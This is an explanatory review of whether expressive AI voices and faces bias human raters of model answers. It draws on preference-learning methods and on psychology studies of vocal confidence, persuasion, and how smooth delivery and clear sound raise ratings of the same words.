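# Do expressive voices and faces bias human raters of AI model answers?

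## How people rate model answers, and where voice and face come in

Developers of AI models rely on people to judge the models' answers. These judgments help train new models, rank existing ones and decide whether a model's work is good enough to use. Most methods for collecting them were designed for written text. But models now also answer aloud, some through an animated face, and raters who hear or see an answer may be judging the voice or face as well as the content.

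Suppose two recordings answer a question about the boiling point of ethanol with the same sentence, giving it as about 78 degrees Celsius. One voice is flat, and the other is warm, well paced and confident. A rater who hears both and picks the warm one as more accurate has rated the voice, because the words are identical. Hardly anyone would make this mistake with the two transcripts side by side. In real rating work, however, the words also differ, the rater often doesn't know the right answer, and nobody can tell from the vote alone how much the voice influenced it.

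### Collecting ratings and using them

Raters mostly judge answers in one of two ways. In pairwise choice, they pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. In numerical scoring, they score each answer on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, explain that pairwise choice is appealing because people struggle to score quality consistently on an absolute scale but can say fairly reliably which of two things is better.

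Some studies collect both scores and choices between answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had some participants read model answers and others hear them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated answers on a slider from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect"), with the number hidden to prevent anchoring, and then picked one of two answers or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip in full once before continuing.

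Researchers call the records of such choices and scores preference data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset, which are simply correct. Preference data are judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller "may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong". A written answer can convey confidence only through its wording, but a spoken answer can also convey it through the voice.

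The best-known use of preference data is training. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The reward model stands in for the raters and can score far more answers than any group of people could.

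To get from choices to scores, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength *s* and fits in one line:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If the two strengths are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of one unit gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change the chances. Training adjusts the strengths until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

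The formula does not account for why people chose as they did. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), says that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. If annotators relied partly on the voice, then the voice affects the score, unless someone adds a separate term for delivery.

Ranking models uses the same arithmetic, but with one strength for each model instead of each answer. *Voice Showdown* by Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) describes a public ranking run by the data company Scale. Users of a chat platform occasionally hear two spoken replies to their own prompt, without knowing which models produced them, and vote for one. They can then tick why they disliked the other: the model misheard them, its response was insufficient, or it sounded worse. The ranking uses the votes but not these reasons, and each vote combines content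 and sound in whatever proportion the user applied.

People also rate answers when they check a model's work, accepting or rejecting a diagnosis it recommends or a task it has finished. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe this as the dominant way of combining predictive AI with human experts. The decision amounts to a rating with only two values, but its consequences are immediate. A wrongly approved diagnosis goes to a patient, whereas a skewed vote in a ranking lowers a model's score by a few points.

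### Two ways to make a model speak

The older way to build a voice assistant is to chain three systems together, which engineers call a cascade. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and its responses were slow and stilted.

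The parts of a cascade pass only text to one another. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that the user's emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech) therefore cannot influence the language model. Even *X-Talk* (2025), which argues for modular systems of this kind, acknowledges that the usual three-stage design makes poor use of intonation and emphasis. The text-to-speech software likewise receives only the finished text, with no indication of how sure the language model was of it. Its intonation follows the sentence, rising for a question, but its general manner stays close to whatever the developer chose.

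Here, a speech-to-speech model is one that takes in sound and generates speech itself, though engineers also use the term for whole systems, including cascades. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for building such models. Cascades add delay, and recognition mistakes carry through to every later step. Some tasks also depend on more than the words. The paper gives the example of sarcasm, where a speaker's tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

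Because such a model generates the sound along with the words, its delivery can change from one answer to the next, for example from brisk when giving a train time to gentle when discussing a bereavement. AI companies have begun to offer this as a feature. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called "affective dialog", which lets the Gemini model adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains that developers can shape an agent's tone, pace and conversational style with written instructions.

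Models that can vary their delivery don't necessarily do it well. *ParaS2S* (2025) tested how suitably speech-to-speech models responded to emotion and tone, and found that they did no better than cascades. The team then trained a model with a reward that scored both the content and the speaking style of a reply directly from the audio, which improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 10%. So developers already optimise delivery, at least in research.

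The difference between the two designs matters for raters. In a cascade with one fixed voice, delivery is roughly constant, so a pleasant voice benefits every answer from that system. In a speech-to-speech model, delivery can vary from answer to answer, so a wrong answer may sound certain and a right one hesitant.

In the newest systems, one model may speak an answer that another model produced. GPT-Live handles the conversation but passes harder questions to another model in the background, GPT-5.5 at launch, and speaks the result when it comes back. A confident tone therefore may not reflect how well the work went.

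In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT. That figure includes people who use Dictation, which turns speech into text, so fewer hear a spoken reply. The variety of voices is growing too, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced a Google model with more than 2,000. A face adds other features that can vary, such as gaze, smiles and head movements, and a designer can set all of these without changing the wording of the answer.

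### Presentation bias and ordinary taste

Presentation bias occurs when an answer's delivery changes how people rate its content, even though the content stays the same. Delivery includes tone, pace, smoothness, sound quality and facial expression. A preference for one voice over another is not always presentation bias.

People can reasonably prefer one style of delivery to another. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported that users could change the speed, tone and accent of Google's assistant. Someone who is hard of hearing has a good reason to slow it down. When raters compared GPT-Live with its predecessor in conversations of five to ten minutes, OpenAI asked them how pleasant and natural the conversations felt, so they were right to consider delivery. OpenAI measured scientific reasoning separately, using a set of expert-level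 questions called GPQA.

Lambert goes further and treats style as a large part of what preference training is for. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through before resting. Most people would want the warmer reply, and learning to give it makes a model more useful.

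Tone should not affect the rating when a rater is asked which answer is more accurate or whether an argument is sound. But many rating tasks only ask which response is better, and a rater who counts the voice toward "better" is following the instructions. A developer who then reads the vote as evidence that the winning model knows more is making a mistake.

Some effects of delivery look like presentation bias but are really differences in the content that reaches the rater. A muffled recording may cause a rater to miss the word "not". Prosody can also carry meaning, as with sarcasm, so answers with identical transcripts may differ in content. A fair test needs two deliveries that are intelligible and express the same claim.

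It is reasonable to listen to a human speaker's tone, because people who hesitate are often unsure, and a listener who takes this into account will sometimes judge better than someone who reads a transcript. The same would be true of an AI voice if it sounded more certain when the answer was more likely to be right. Whether a given system's voice does this has to be tested, and a rater usually has no way to find out. Even if it did, tone could not help the rater in the ethanol example, because both recordings make the same claim and are therefore equally accurate.

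People who rate model answers show some sign of this problem. In the 2026 experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners rated both the answer and the sound quality of each clip. Higher ratings for sound went with higher ratings for the answer, even though the researchers had chosen a neutral voice and replaced clips that had audible flaws. This is a correlation, and people who liked an answer may have rated its sound more generously as a result. The answer slider ran from terrible to perfect, so the result concerns general quality, not accuracy in particular.

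Stronger evidence is scarce. The same researchers say that direct comparisons of preferences across text and speech are rare, and that the standard way to get preference data for speech is to run text written for reading through text-to-speech software. In their earlier review, Broukhim and colleagues screened roughly 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio, including music. Much of the relevant research therefore concerns people listening to human speakers, or to synthetic speech outside any rating task. Its results may carry over to raters of model answers, but this needs to be tested.

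### Raised scores and lost discrimination

Delivery can distort ratings of content in two ways that call for different remedies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters who hear a flat voice give correct answers an average of 75 points out of 100 and incorrect answers 55. A warmer voice might raise both averages by 10 points, to 85 and 65, leaving the 20-point gap unchanged. Or it might leave correct answers at 75 and raise incorrect ones to 70, in which case the raters would lose most of their discrimination, meaning how well their scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

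If half the answers are correct, the overall average rises by 10 points with the voice that simply raises scores, but by only 7.5 points with the voice that makes raters worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who looked only at averages would worry more about the first voice, even though the second is the greater concern.

The effect of raised scores depends on how they are used. When raters choose between two answers in the same voice, an equal lift to both cancels out because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in strength. If only one answer has the warm voice, the lift doesn't cancel, and a lift of one unit of strength turns an even contest into a 73% win rate for that answer. With a pass mark of 60 for approval, the typical incorrect answer fails in the flat voice and passes in the warm one. An evaluator who knows the size of the lift can subtract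 it or raise the pass mark. But if raters become less able to tell good answers from bad ones, the evaluator can't correct for this, because the scores no longer contain the information that separated them.

Berger and colleagues make a similar distinction for people who receive AI advice. They use signal detection theory to separate a person's general readiness to rely on advice from the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Their data cover more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. People were reluctant to take the AI's advice and not very good at telling when it was correct.

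These figures show why a general rise in trust is not always harmful. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. If a persuasive voice made people 20 percentage points more willing to switch in both situations, they would gain about 4.2 correct decisions per hundred and lose about 2.6, for a net gain of about 1.6. If the voice made only wrong advice more convincing, so that people accepted it 34% of the time as well, they would lose about 1.8 correct decisions per hundred and gain none. The advice in these datasets came as labels or probabilities, without a voice, so the arithmetic illustrates this difference but does not measure any effect of delivery. It also counts all errors as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when a single wrong approval could be very harmful.

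A study has to include both correct and incorrect answers, and record which are which, to show whether raters are giving higher scores or getting worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Experiments that only measure how much listeners trust a voice cannot distinguish between these two effects.

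## How pitch, pace and loudness make a speaker sound certain and honest

People judge how certain and honest a speaker is partly from the sound of the voice. Psychologists have studied which vocal features affect these judgments, mostly using recordings of human speakers. Developers can set many of the same features in a synthetic voice, so the findings suggest what raters might respond to in a spoken answer.

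### One pattern for certainty and honesty

Many studies of vocal confidence ask actors or volunteers to sound sure or doubtful and then measure the recordings. But someone acting confident may also act dominant, and in natural speech pitch, pace and loudness tend to change together. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) began with listeners' judgments instead.

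A man and a woman recorded ten made-up French-sounding words, such as "bazin" and "vizou". Software flattened the pitch of each recording and evened out its loudness and length. It then changed all three at random from moment to moment within the word, staying inside the range of natural speech. Each trial paired two versions of the same word by the same speaker, so neither the word nor the speaker could explain a choice between them.

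Twenty French listeners heard 880 pairs in each of two sessions a week apart, though one missed the second session. In one session they picked the version that sounded more certain, and in the other the version in which the speaker seemed to be lying.

The researchers then analysed the choices using a method called reverse correlation. For each point in the word, they compared the average pitch of the versions a listener judged certain with that of the versions the listener passed over. Because the changes were random, a feature that doesn't affect the judgment shows an average difference near zero. If a listener favours words whose pitch falls at the end, the chosen versions will end lower on average over hundreds of pairs. Repeating this for loudness and duration gives a profile of what certainty sounds like to that listener, without anyone having to guess beforehand which features matter.

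The profiles for certainty and honesty were nearly the same. Speakers sounded certain and honest when their pitch fell towards the end of the word, when they began it loudly, and when they spoke quickly with steady pitch and pace, although the effect of overall speed on honesty was borderline. Average pitch made no reliable difference to either judgment. The experiment had only 19 listeners, so it could have missed a small difference between the profiles, but probably not a large one.

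Listeners picked the same version as both certain and honest in 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. They agreed with themselves only somewhat more often. When the researchers secretly repeated a tenth of the pairs within each session, listeners made the same choice 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty. The judgments are noisy, and much of their consistent part is shared between certainty and honesty.

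Goupil and colleagues think the pattern comes from mental effort. Someone who is struggling to remember a word or invent a lie tends to speak more slowly, with a higher and less stable pitch. Effort also disturbs the usual fall in pitch and loudness as a speaker's breath runs out. On this view, effort can make people sound doubtful without their meaning to, but anyone can also put on a doubtful voice deliberately.

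If the pattern comes from the body, it should not depend on knowing a particular language. When the researchers played the same made-up words to 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French, these listeners rated certainty just as French listeners did. This supports the idea, but the three languages are related, and the researchers want to see it tested on speakers of more distant ones.

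People also pick up the pattern without trying. In a memory test, 40 French listeners heard six made-up words and then had to recognise one of them in writing. Nobody had mentioned tone of voice, yet they remembered words spoken in a doubtful or dishonest manner slightly better. When the researchers later asked them how speakers who are certain sound, they disagreed about most features. Most said that such speakers have lower voices, but average pitch had made no difference in the original experiment. So a rater's claim that the voice had no influence is weak evidence that it had none.

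### When the speaker might be bluffing

In a follow-up, two new groups of 20 listeners rated made-up words that carried the patterns from the first experiment. One group learned that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and rated how certain they were. The other group learned that the speakers had been playing a poker game that involved bluffing, and rated how likely they were to be lying.

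In the certainty group, 17 of the 20 listeners rated the falling, brisk pattern as more certain, and none rated it as less certain. In the poker group, eight listeners thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying, but seven thought the confident-sounding ones were, presumably because they expected a bluffer to put on a confident voice.

Goupil and colleagues conclude that knowing a speaker may deceive changes how listeners judge honesty but not how they judge certainty. The evidence about honesty is good, but the evidence about certainty is less secure because the people who rated certainty never heard the poker story. Listeners who suspect a bluff might also doubt that a confident-sounding speaker is sure, and this design could not detect that.

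Comparing average ratings can miss presentation bias, as the split in the poker group shows. Fifteen of the 20 listeners responded to the voice, but in opposite directions, so their ratings largely cancelled out. Similarly, if some raters trust a polished AI voice and others are suspicious of it, the average score for model answers might barely change even though the delivery affected most individual ratings.

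### Speakers who try to persuade

Made-up words have no content to rate, so they can't show whether a confident voice changes what people think of a real message. To test this, Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked ordinary people to read the same text aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener. For the persuasive reading, they had a chance to win a $50 gift card if they succeeded. Each listener heard one recording.

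The table gives most effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At a *d* of 0.2, which is small, a random listener who heard the persuasive reading would give a higher score than a random listener from the other group about 56% of the time.

| Experiment | Message | Listeners | Effect on attitude or choice | Effect on perceived confidence |
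|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A television review, read by 24 speakers | 713 | *d* = 0.15 | *d* = 0.22 |
| 2 | A television review, read by 49 speakers | 1,104 | *d* = 0.18 | *d* = 0.19 |
| 3 | Reviews of a short task, written and read by 45 speakers | 1,086 | *d* = 0.28 | *d* = 0.32 |
| 4 | Reviews of a short task, by two speakers chosen from 44 | 1,313 | 81% chose the task, against 76% | *d* = 0.49 |

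In all four of Van Zant and Berger's experiments, speakers who tried to persuade sounded more confident, and listeners viewed what they recommended more favorably. The effect was small in the first three. In the fourth, listeners chose which task to do for the rest of the study, so the voice influenced a decision as well as an opinion. However, Van Zant and Berger picked the two speakers for that experiment because their recordings differed in loudness and little else, and they warn that the pair may have been unusually persuasive.

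Telling listeners about the speaker's motive did not remove the effect of a persuasive voice. In the first experiment, half the listeners saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Both disclosures made people like the television less (*d* = 0.16 and 0.32), but the persuasive reading still raised their opinion of it. Disclosure did not detectably weaken the voice's effect in either experiment. But an experiment just large enough to detect a small effect will usually miss a moderate change in that effect, so disclosure may help somewhat.

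In the third experiment, listeners noticed attempts to persuade by voice about as readily as attempts to persuade by wording, but only the attempts by voice persuaded them. In the fourth, listeners rated the persuasive readings as more sincere (5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), even though the speakers had said the same words both times and knew no more about the task on the second reading than on the first.

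Van Zant and Berger measured the recordings and found that speakers trying to persuade listeners spoke louder, varied their loudness more and raised their pitch. Across the first three experiments, only loudness and its variation were associated with more favourable attitudes among listeners. The 44 speakers recorded for the fourth experiment raised their volume by an average of only one decibel.

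This differs from the results with made-up words, where a fall in pitch mattered and average loudness did not. The measurements may partly explain the difference. Van Zant and Berger measured the rise or fall in pitch only at the end of each recording, and their speakers hardly changed it between readings. Software that alters pitch at random produces far more variation for listeners to respond to. The researchers also disagree about average pitch. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, a review by Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), describes several experiments in which a digitally lowered voice sounded more confident. The findings are more consistent for falling pitch at the end of a phrase and, within limits, for a brisk pace.

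Opinions of the televisions and tasks were also matters of taste. Listeners seem to have inferred that a speaker who sounded sure really liked the task. When a speaker sounds sure of a fact, the corresponding inference is that the speaker knows it. Van Zant and Berger suggest that pace, pauses and falling pitch may matter more for statements of fact, but they did not test this.

### How closely people are listening

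The effect of a confident voice also depends on how much thought the listener gives to the message. Guyer and colleagues organise the evidence around the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the content, which depends on people having both the ability and the motivation to do so.

People who can't or won't think carefully may rely on the speaker's voice instead, assuming that someone who sounds sure is probably right. In one experiment in the review by Guyer and colleagues, listeners had to keep an eight-digit number in mind and learned that the researchers might discard their answers. A lower-pitched voice sounded more confident to them and made their attitudes more favourable. It did not make the thoughts they listed about the topic more positive, so they seem to have based their attitudes directly on the voice.

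The lower voice also swayed careful listeners in the same experiment, who worked without distractions and felt responsible for their answers. It made their thoughts about the topic more positive, which in turn made their attitudes more positive. According to the review, this is most likely when the information is ambiguous. A conscientious rater might therefore judge an answer more favorably when it is spoken in a confident voice, if the answer is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

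Between these extremes, a confident voice may lead people to pay more attention. Vaughan-Johnston (2024) and four co-authors tested this in three experiments, with 277 students in Spain, 321 students in Canada and 447 online workers in Britain. Participants heard strong or weak arguments for either a tax on junk food or a plan for students to work in exchange for tuition. The researchers neither distracted them nor gave them a particular reason to concentrate. Software raised or lowered the pitch of only the last word in selected sentences, which made up about half of the sentences in the first two experiments.

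Falling pitch made the speaker sound more confident and widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, but it did not make the message more persuasive overall. In the Spanish experiment, strong arguments led to attitudes 0.82 points more favourable than weak ones on a seven-point scale when the pitch fell, but only 0.21 points when it rose. In the Canadian experiment, the gaps were 1.57 and 0.71, and falling pitch made strong arguments significantly more persuasive and weak ones significantly less so. Canadian listeners who heard falling pitch also listed a larger share of relevant thoughts (76% against 67%), which suggests that they paid closer attention to the arguments.

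With the confident voice, listeners' attitudes differed more between good and bad arguments. Very fast speech, which can also signal confidence, may have the opposite effect. Guyer and colleagues cite experiments in which it narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments because listeners could not keep up. If the same holds for answers to factual questions, a brisk voice that raters can barely follow would harm their judgments more than a confident voice they can follow.

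Under some conditions, vocal confidence has little or no effect. In another experiment in the review, attentive listeners heard a confident or hesitant voice advertise a course. The confident voice made a public speaking course more attractive, because the voice was itself evidence of what the course could teach, but it made no difference for a photography course. In the British experiment, falling pitch widened the gap between strong and weak arguments when it occurred in 75% of sentences, but not when it occurred in 25%.

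This whole body of work calls for caution. Vaughan-Johnston did not preregister the three experiments, and several key results only just reached statistical significance. The effect did not appear in a fourth, unpublished experiment on its own, although it held when the team pooled all four. Vaughan-Johnston and three of the co-authors also wrote the review with others, so the two papers are not independent. The theory can also accommodate a confident voice that helps, harms or does nothing, so it gives a firm prediction only if researchers know beforehand how carefully people will listen.

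Nobody in these experiments was rating model answers, and people who do probably vary in how carefully they listen. Someone who is paid by the item and hurrying through hundreds of comparisons may use the voice as a shortcut. A doctor checking a single diagnosis has more reason to think about the content, but the voice could still lead the doctor to judge a doubtful case too charitably. Telling raters to ignore the voice may not solve the problem. According to Guyer and colleagues, people who believe a voice has swayed them sometimes overcorrect so much that they find a hesitant speaker more persuasive than a confident one.

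### Whether listeners are right to use the voice

It makes sense for listeners to consider how sure a speaker sounds if people who sound sure usually know what they are talking about, and some evidence suggests that they do. Guyer and colleagues describe a study by Brennan and Williams in which people answered trivia questions aloud. When their answers were wrong, they used rising pitch twice as often as falling pitch. This suggests that speakers' doubts affect their voices, but we would also need to know how often rising pitch accompanies correct answers to judge how much it tells a listener.

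Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, measured the link directly. They taught 40 students, most of them Dutch or German, the English translations of 35 Lithuanian words. The students saw a Lithuanian word, said the translation aloud and then marked their confidence on a slider. This produced 5,186 usable recordings. Each student sat alone with a computer, so they were not trying to impress a listener.

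The vocal features linked to accuracy differed from those linked to confidence. Correct answers tended to be louder than incorrect ones (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Answers that rose in pitch at the end tended to come from less confident students (also 0.12, ignoring the sign), but the rise had almost no relationship with whether the answer was correct (0.04). Wilschut and colleagues suggest that people automatically say a well-remembered word with more force, whereas the rise at the end reflects a later judgment about whether the answer was right. Goupil and Aucouturier found the same difference in an earlier experiment, in which people named words that had flashed briefly on a screen.

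These correlations are too small to help much with a single answer. Suppose a listener hears one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person and picks the louder one. If loudness correlates with accuracy at 0.12 and follows a bell curve for both correct and incorrect answers, the listener would be right about 57% of the time. Picking the answer whose pitch falls more at the end would give about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The students' own confidence ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.39, which gives about 73% on the same assumptions.

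Pitch is only weakly correlated with accuracy because it is only a partial guide to how sure the speaker feels, and that feeling only partly predicts whether the speaker is right. Multiplying the two correlations, 0.12 and 0.39, gives about 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Wilschut and colleagues measured. A listener may therefore judge a speaker's confidence correctly and still learn very little about whether the answer is correct.

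Pace is a worse guide because listeners may draw the wrong conclusion from it. They usually hear fast speech as confident, but in this experiment the confident and correct answers were spoken more slowly. A listener who picked the faster of two answers would have been right less than half the time. The students gave one-word answers, and the researchers note that uncertain people may pause more in longer speech and so talk more slowly overall. Even if fast speech is a sign of confidence in whole sentences, it can mislead listeners in short factual answers, which people often want from a voice assistant.

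The case is weaker still when speakers have a motive to persuade. In Van Zant and Berger's experiments, speakers became more convincing when they could win a prize, although they had learned nothing new. Wilschut and colleagues recorded people who had no reason to perform, and the link between voice and knowledge is probably most reliable in such cases. Goupil and colleagues likewise accept that no vocal sign reliably reveals a liar, since liars can control their delivery. Listeners can therefore reasonably give some weight to the voice of a person who has nothing to gain, especially if they know how that person normally sounds. They have much less reason to do so with a stranger who wants to persuade them.

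### Why a synthetic voice may be different

All of this evidence comes from human voices, some of them digitally altered, so any conclusion about AI voices is an inference from how the systems work. A person's voice is linked to what they know through their body and their own sense of being right. Text-to-speech software does not breathe, and in a cascade, where it reads out a language model's text, the model's uncertainty can affect the speech only through wording such as "I think", which also appears in the transcript.

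A typical synthetic voice reads statements fluently, at a steady pace and with falling pitch at the end. Similar features make people sound certain and honest. A developer who chooses such a voice for its clarity may therefore make every answer, right or wrong, sound sincere.

Speech-to-speech models are harder to predict. They learn from recordings of people, whose delivery varies a little with what they know, so a model might learn to sound hesitant when its answer is unreliable. It might equally learn which tone suits which kind of sentence, and state false facts as firmly as true ones. A developer's instruction to sound confident could also override any link between the model's tone and the reliability of its answers, much as the gift card did for Van Zant and Berger's speakers.

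Researchers could test whether a particular voice helps listeners tell correct answers from incorrect ones by asking the system many questions with known answers, several times each, to get both correct and incorrect replies to the same question. They would measure the pitch, pace and loudness of each reply against that voice's usual level, then compare correct and incorrect replies to the same question. Comparing replies to different questions could mislead them, because a system might use a graver tone for medical topics, which may also be harder, and its tone would then seem related to its errors even if it depended only on the subject.

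The sound would also have to predict correctness better than the transcript alone, or raters would gain nothing by listening. The test should include replies from a model instructed to sound confident, since raters usually can't see the developer's instructions. Researchers would need to repeat the test for each new voice and model version.

Even if a reply's sound were measurably linked to whether it is correct, listeners could rely on the sound only if they noticed the differences and interpreted them correctly. The findings on pace suggest they may not. The direct test is to have one group read the replies and another hear them, and see whether the listeners are better at telling correct replies from incorrect ones.

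## How smooth delivery and clear sound raise ratings of the same words

A voice can also affect ratings by making an answer easier or harder to take in. The same sentence is harder to follow when the speaker stumbles or the line is bad. Psychologists call ease of understanding "processing fluency", and their experiments suggest that people often mistake it for a merit of the message or the speaker.

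### How ease becomes a better rating

When people take in a message, they also sense how hard it is to follow. Things that have no bearing on whether a claim is true can affect this sense. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many of them, including the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

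People notice that something is hard to process more readily than they notice why. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) reports that people usually blame whatever they are thinking about at the time. A juror straining to hear a witness may therefore decide that the witness is unconvincing. In a 1999 experiment the paper describes, people were also less likely to believe written claims when the font colour stood out poorly from the background.

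This habit is often useful, because muddled arguments are harder to follow and claims that conflict with what someone already knows are harder to take in. It misleads people only when the difficulty comes from something other than the content, such as a cheap microphone.

Fluency, the ease with which listeners take in speech, differs from the cues in pitch and loudness that make a speaker sound certain. Listeners use those cues, rightly or wrongly, to judge the speaker's state of mind, which they can't judge from an echo on the line. Halting delivery slows listeners down and also makes the speaker sound unsure, so experiments on it can't show which of the two effects lowered the ratings. Experiments on sound quality come closer to isolating the effect of fluency, because software degrades a finished recording without changing the speaker's delivery.

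### Smooth and halting lectures

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor explained a scientific concept from the same script. In one she stood facing the camera and spoke fluently without notes, while in the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled. Students rated the fluent version 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting version 1.5.

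The two groups then did about equally well on a memory test. But students who had watched the smooth version had expected to remember about twice as much as they did, while the others had predicted their scores fairly accurately.

Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture from a real course because a one-minute video with the instructor in the middle of the screen gives students little besides the instructor to judge. Students saw animated slides and heard the instructor but did not see him or her. The lecture had a smooth version and a halting one, with the same slides, timing and information. In the halting version, the instructor stumbled, said "um" a lot and sometimes trailed off. Students predicted their score on a 20-question test, rated the instructor and then took the test.

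| Students analysed | Delay before test | Predicted score, smooth and halting | Actual score, smooth and halting | Effect on rated knowledge | Effect on rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | About a minute | 62% and 62% | 66% and 65% | *d* = 0.72 | *d* = 1.26 |
| 102 | 10 minutes | 44% and 48% | 56% and 62% | *d* = 0.75 | *d* = 0.53 |
| 91 | One day | 63% and 57% | 60% and 52% | *d* = 0.61 | *d* = 1.14 |

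Students thought the instructor knew more when she spoke smoothly, although both groups received the same information. At a *d* of 0.7, a random student from the smooth group would rate her knowledge higher than a random student from the halting group would about 69% of the time. Their higher ratings of her preparation and organisation were fairer, because someone who stumbles through a lecture may well have prepared less.

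The illusion of having learned more from the smooth lecture mostly disappeared. Predicted scores did not differ reliably between the lectures in any of the three experiments, and the only reliable difference in actual scores was the eight-point advantage for the smooth lecture after a day. Most students in the last experiment told Carpenter and colleagues that they had based their predictions on the material and their own ability to learn. The 33 students who said they had relied heavily on the instructor showed the earlier pattern of overconfidence after the smooth lecture but not after the halting one. But only 12 of them had heard the smooth lecture, and the result barely reached statistical significance.

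Greater length does not seem to have protected the students, because the illusion returned when Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) used a 31-minute video in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Students who saw the smooth version rated the instructor higher and thought they had learned more, but they remembered no more, either immediately or a day later. This time the instructor was visible, and the two versions differed in gestures, posture and eye contact as well as in voice, so we can't tell how much the voice contributed.

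The 2016 results suggest that how much a voice sways people rating model answers may depend on what they are asked. Delivery strongly affected students who were judging the speaker, but those judging their own grasp of the material relied mostly on the material. Asking raters whether a particular claim is correct might therefore limit the voice's influence more than asking how good the assistant is. This is a guess based on students judging their own learning, and nobody in these experiments had to spot a mistake, because the lectures were meant to be accurate.

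Carpenter and colleagues recount a famous hoax, reported in a 1973 paper, in which researchers hired a Hollywood actor to lecture medical educators on game theory. They introduced him as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He spoke with great authority for an hour, but his lecture was full of contradictions, vague remarks and irrelevant stories. More than 90% of the audience found it interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax.

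The hoax shows that an expert audience can fail to notice nonsense, but not that the delivery was responsible. No audience heard the same talk in a dull voice for comparison, and the speaker's credentials and jokes may have contributed. Later experiments compared lively and subdued versions of a lecture. Students rated the lively lecturers higher. In most experiments they learned no more from them, but in two they scored about 10% higher on a quiz. The lively versions also contained extra jokes and anecdotes, so the words were not the same.

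### Clear and tinny recordings

Research on sound quality avoids this problem by playing the same performance in two versions. *Good Sound, Good Research* (Newman and Schwarz, 2018) used conference talks and radio interviews with scientists, each in good or poor sound. Listeners thought less of both the researcher and the research when the sound was poor. Schwarz told Scientific American that the same researcher, saying the same thing, seemed less qualified and less convincing. The lower ratings of the research matter more here because they concern the content as well as the speaker.

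The largest experiments also included synthetic speech. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, made clear recordings and used software to make some of them tinny, like a cheap laptop microphone on a video call. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, more than 5,100 people each heard a man, a woman or a computerised voice read one of three scripts, in which the speaker applied for a job, presented themselves as a romantic partner or described a car accident. The researchers had some listeners transcribe the recording to make sure they had understood it.

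Listeners rated the tinny voices as less hirable, less desirable as partners, less credible and less intelligent. The effects held for different accents and for obviously artificial voices. In the job experiments, the difference in hirability between the clear and tinny versions was *d* = 0.35 for the human voice and *d* = 0.43 for the computerised voice. Sound quality evidently still affected people's ratings when they knew a voice was artificial.

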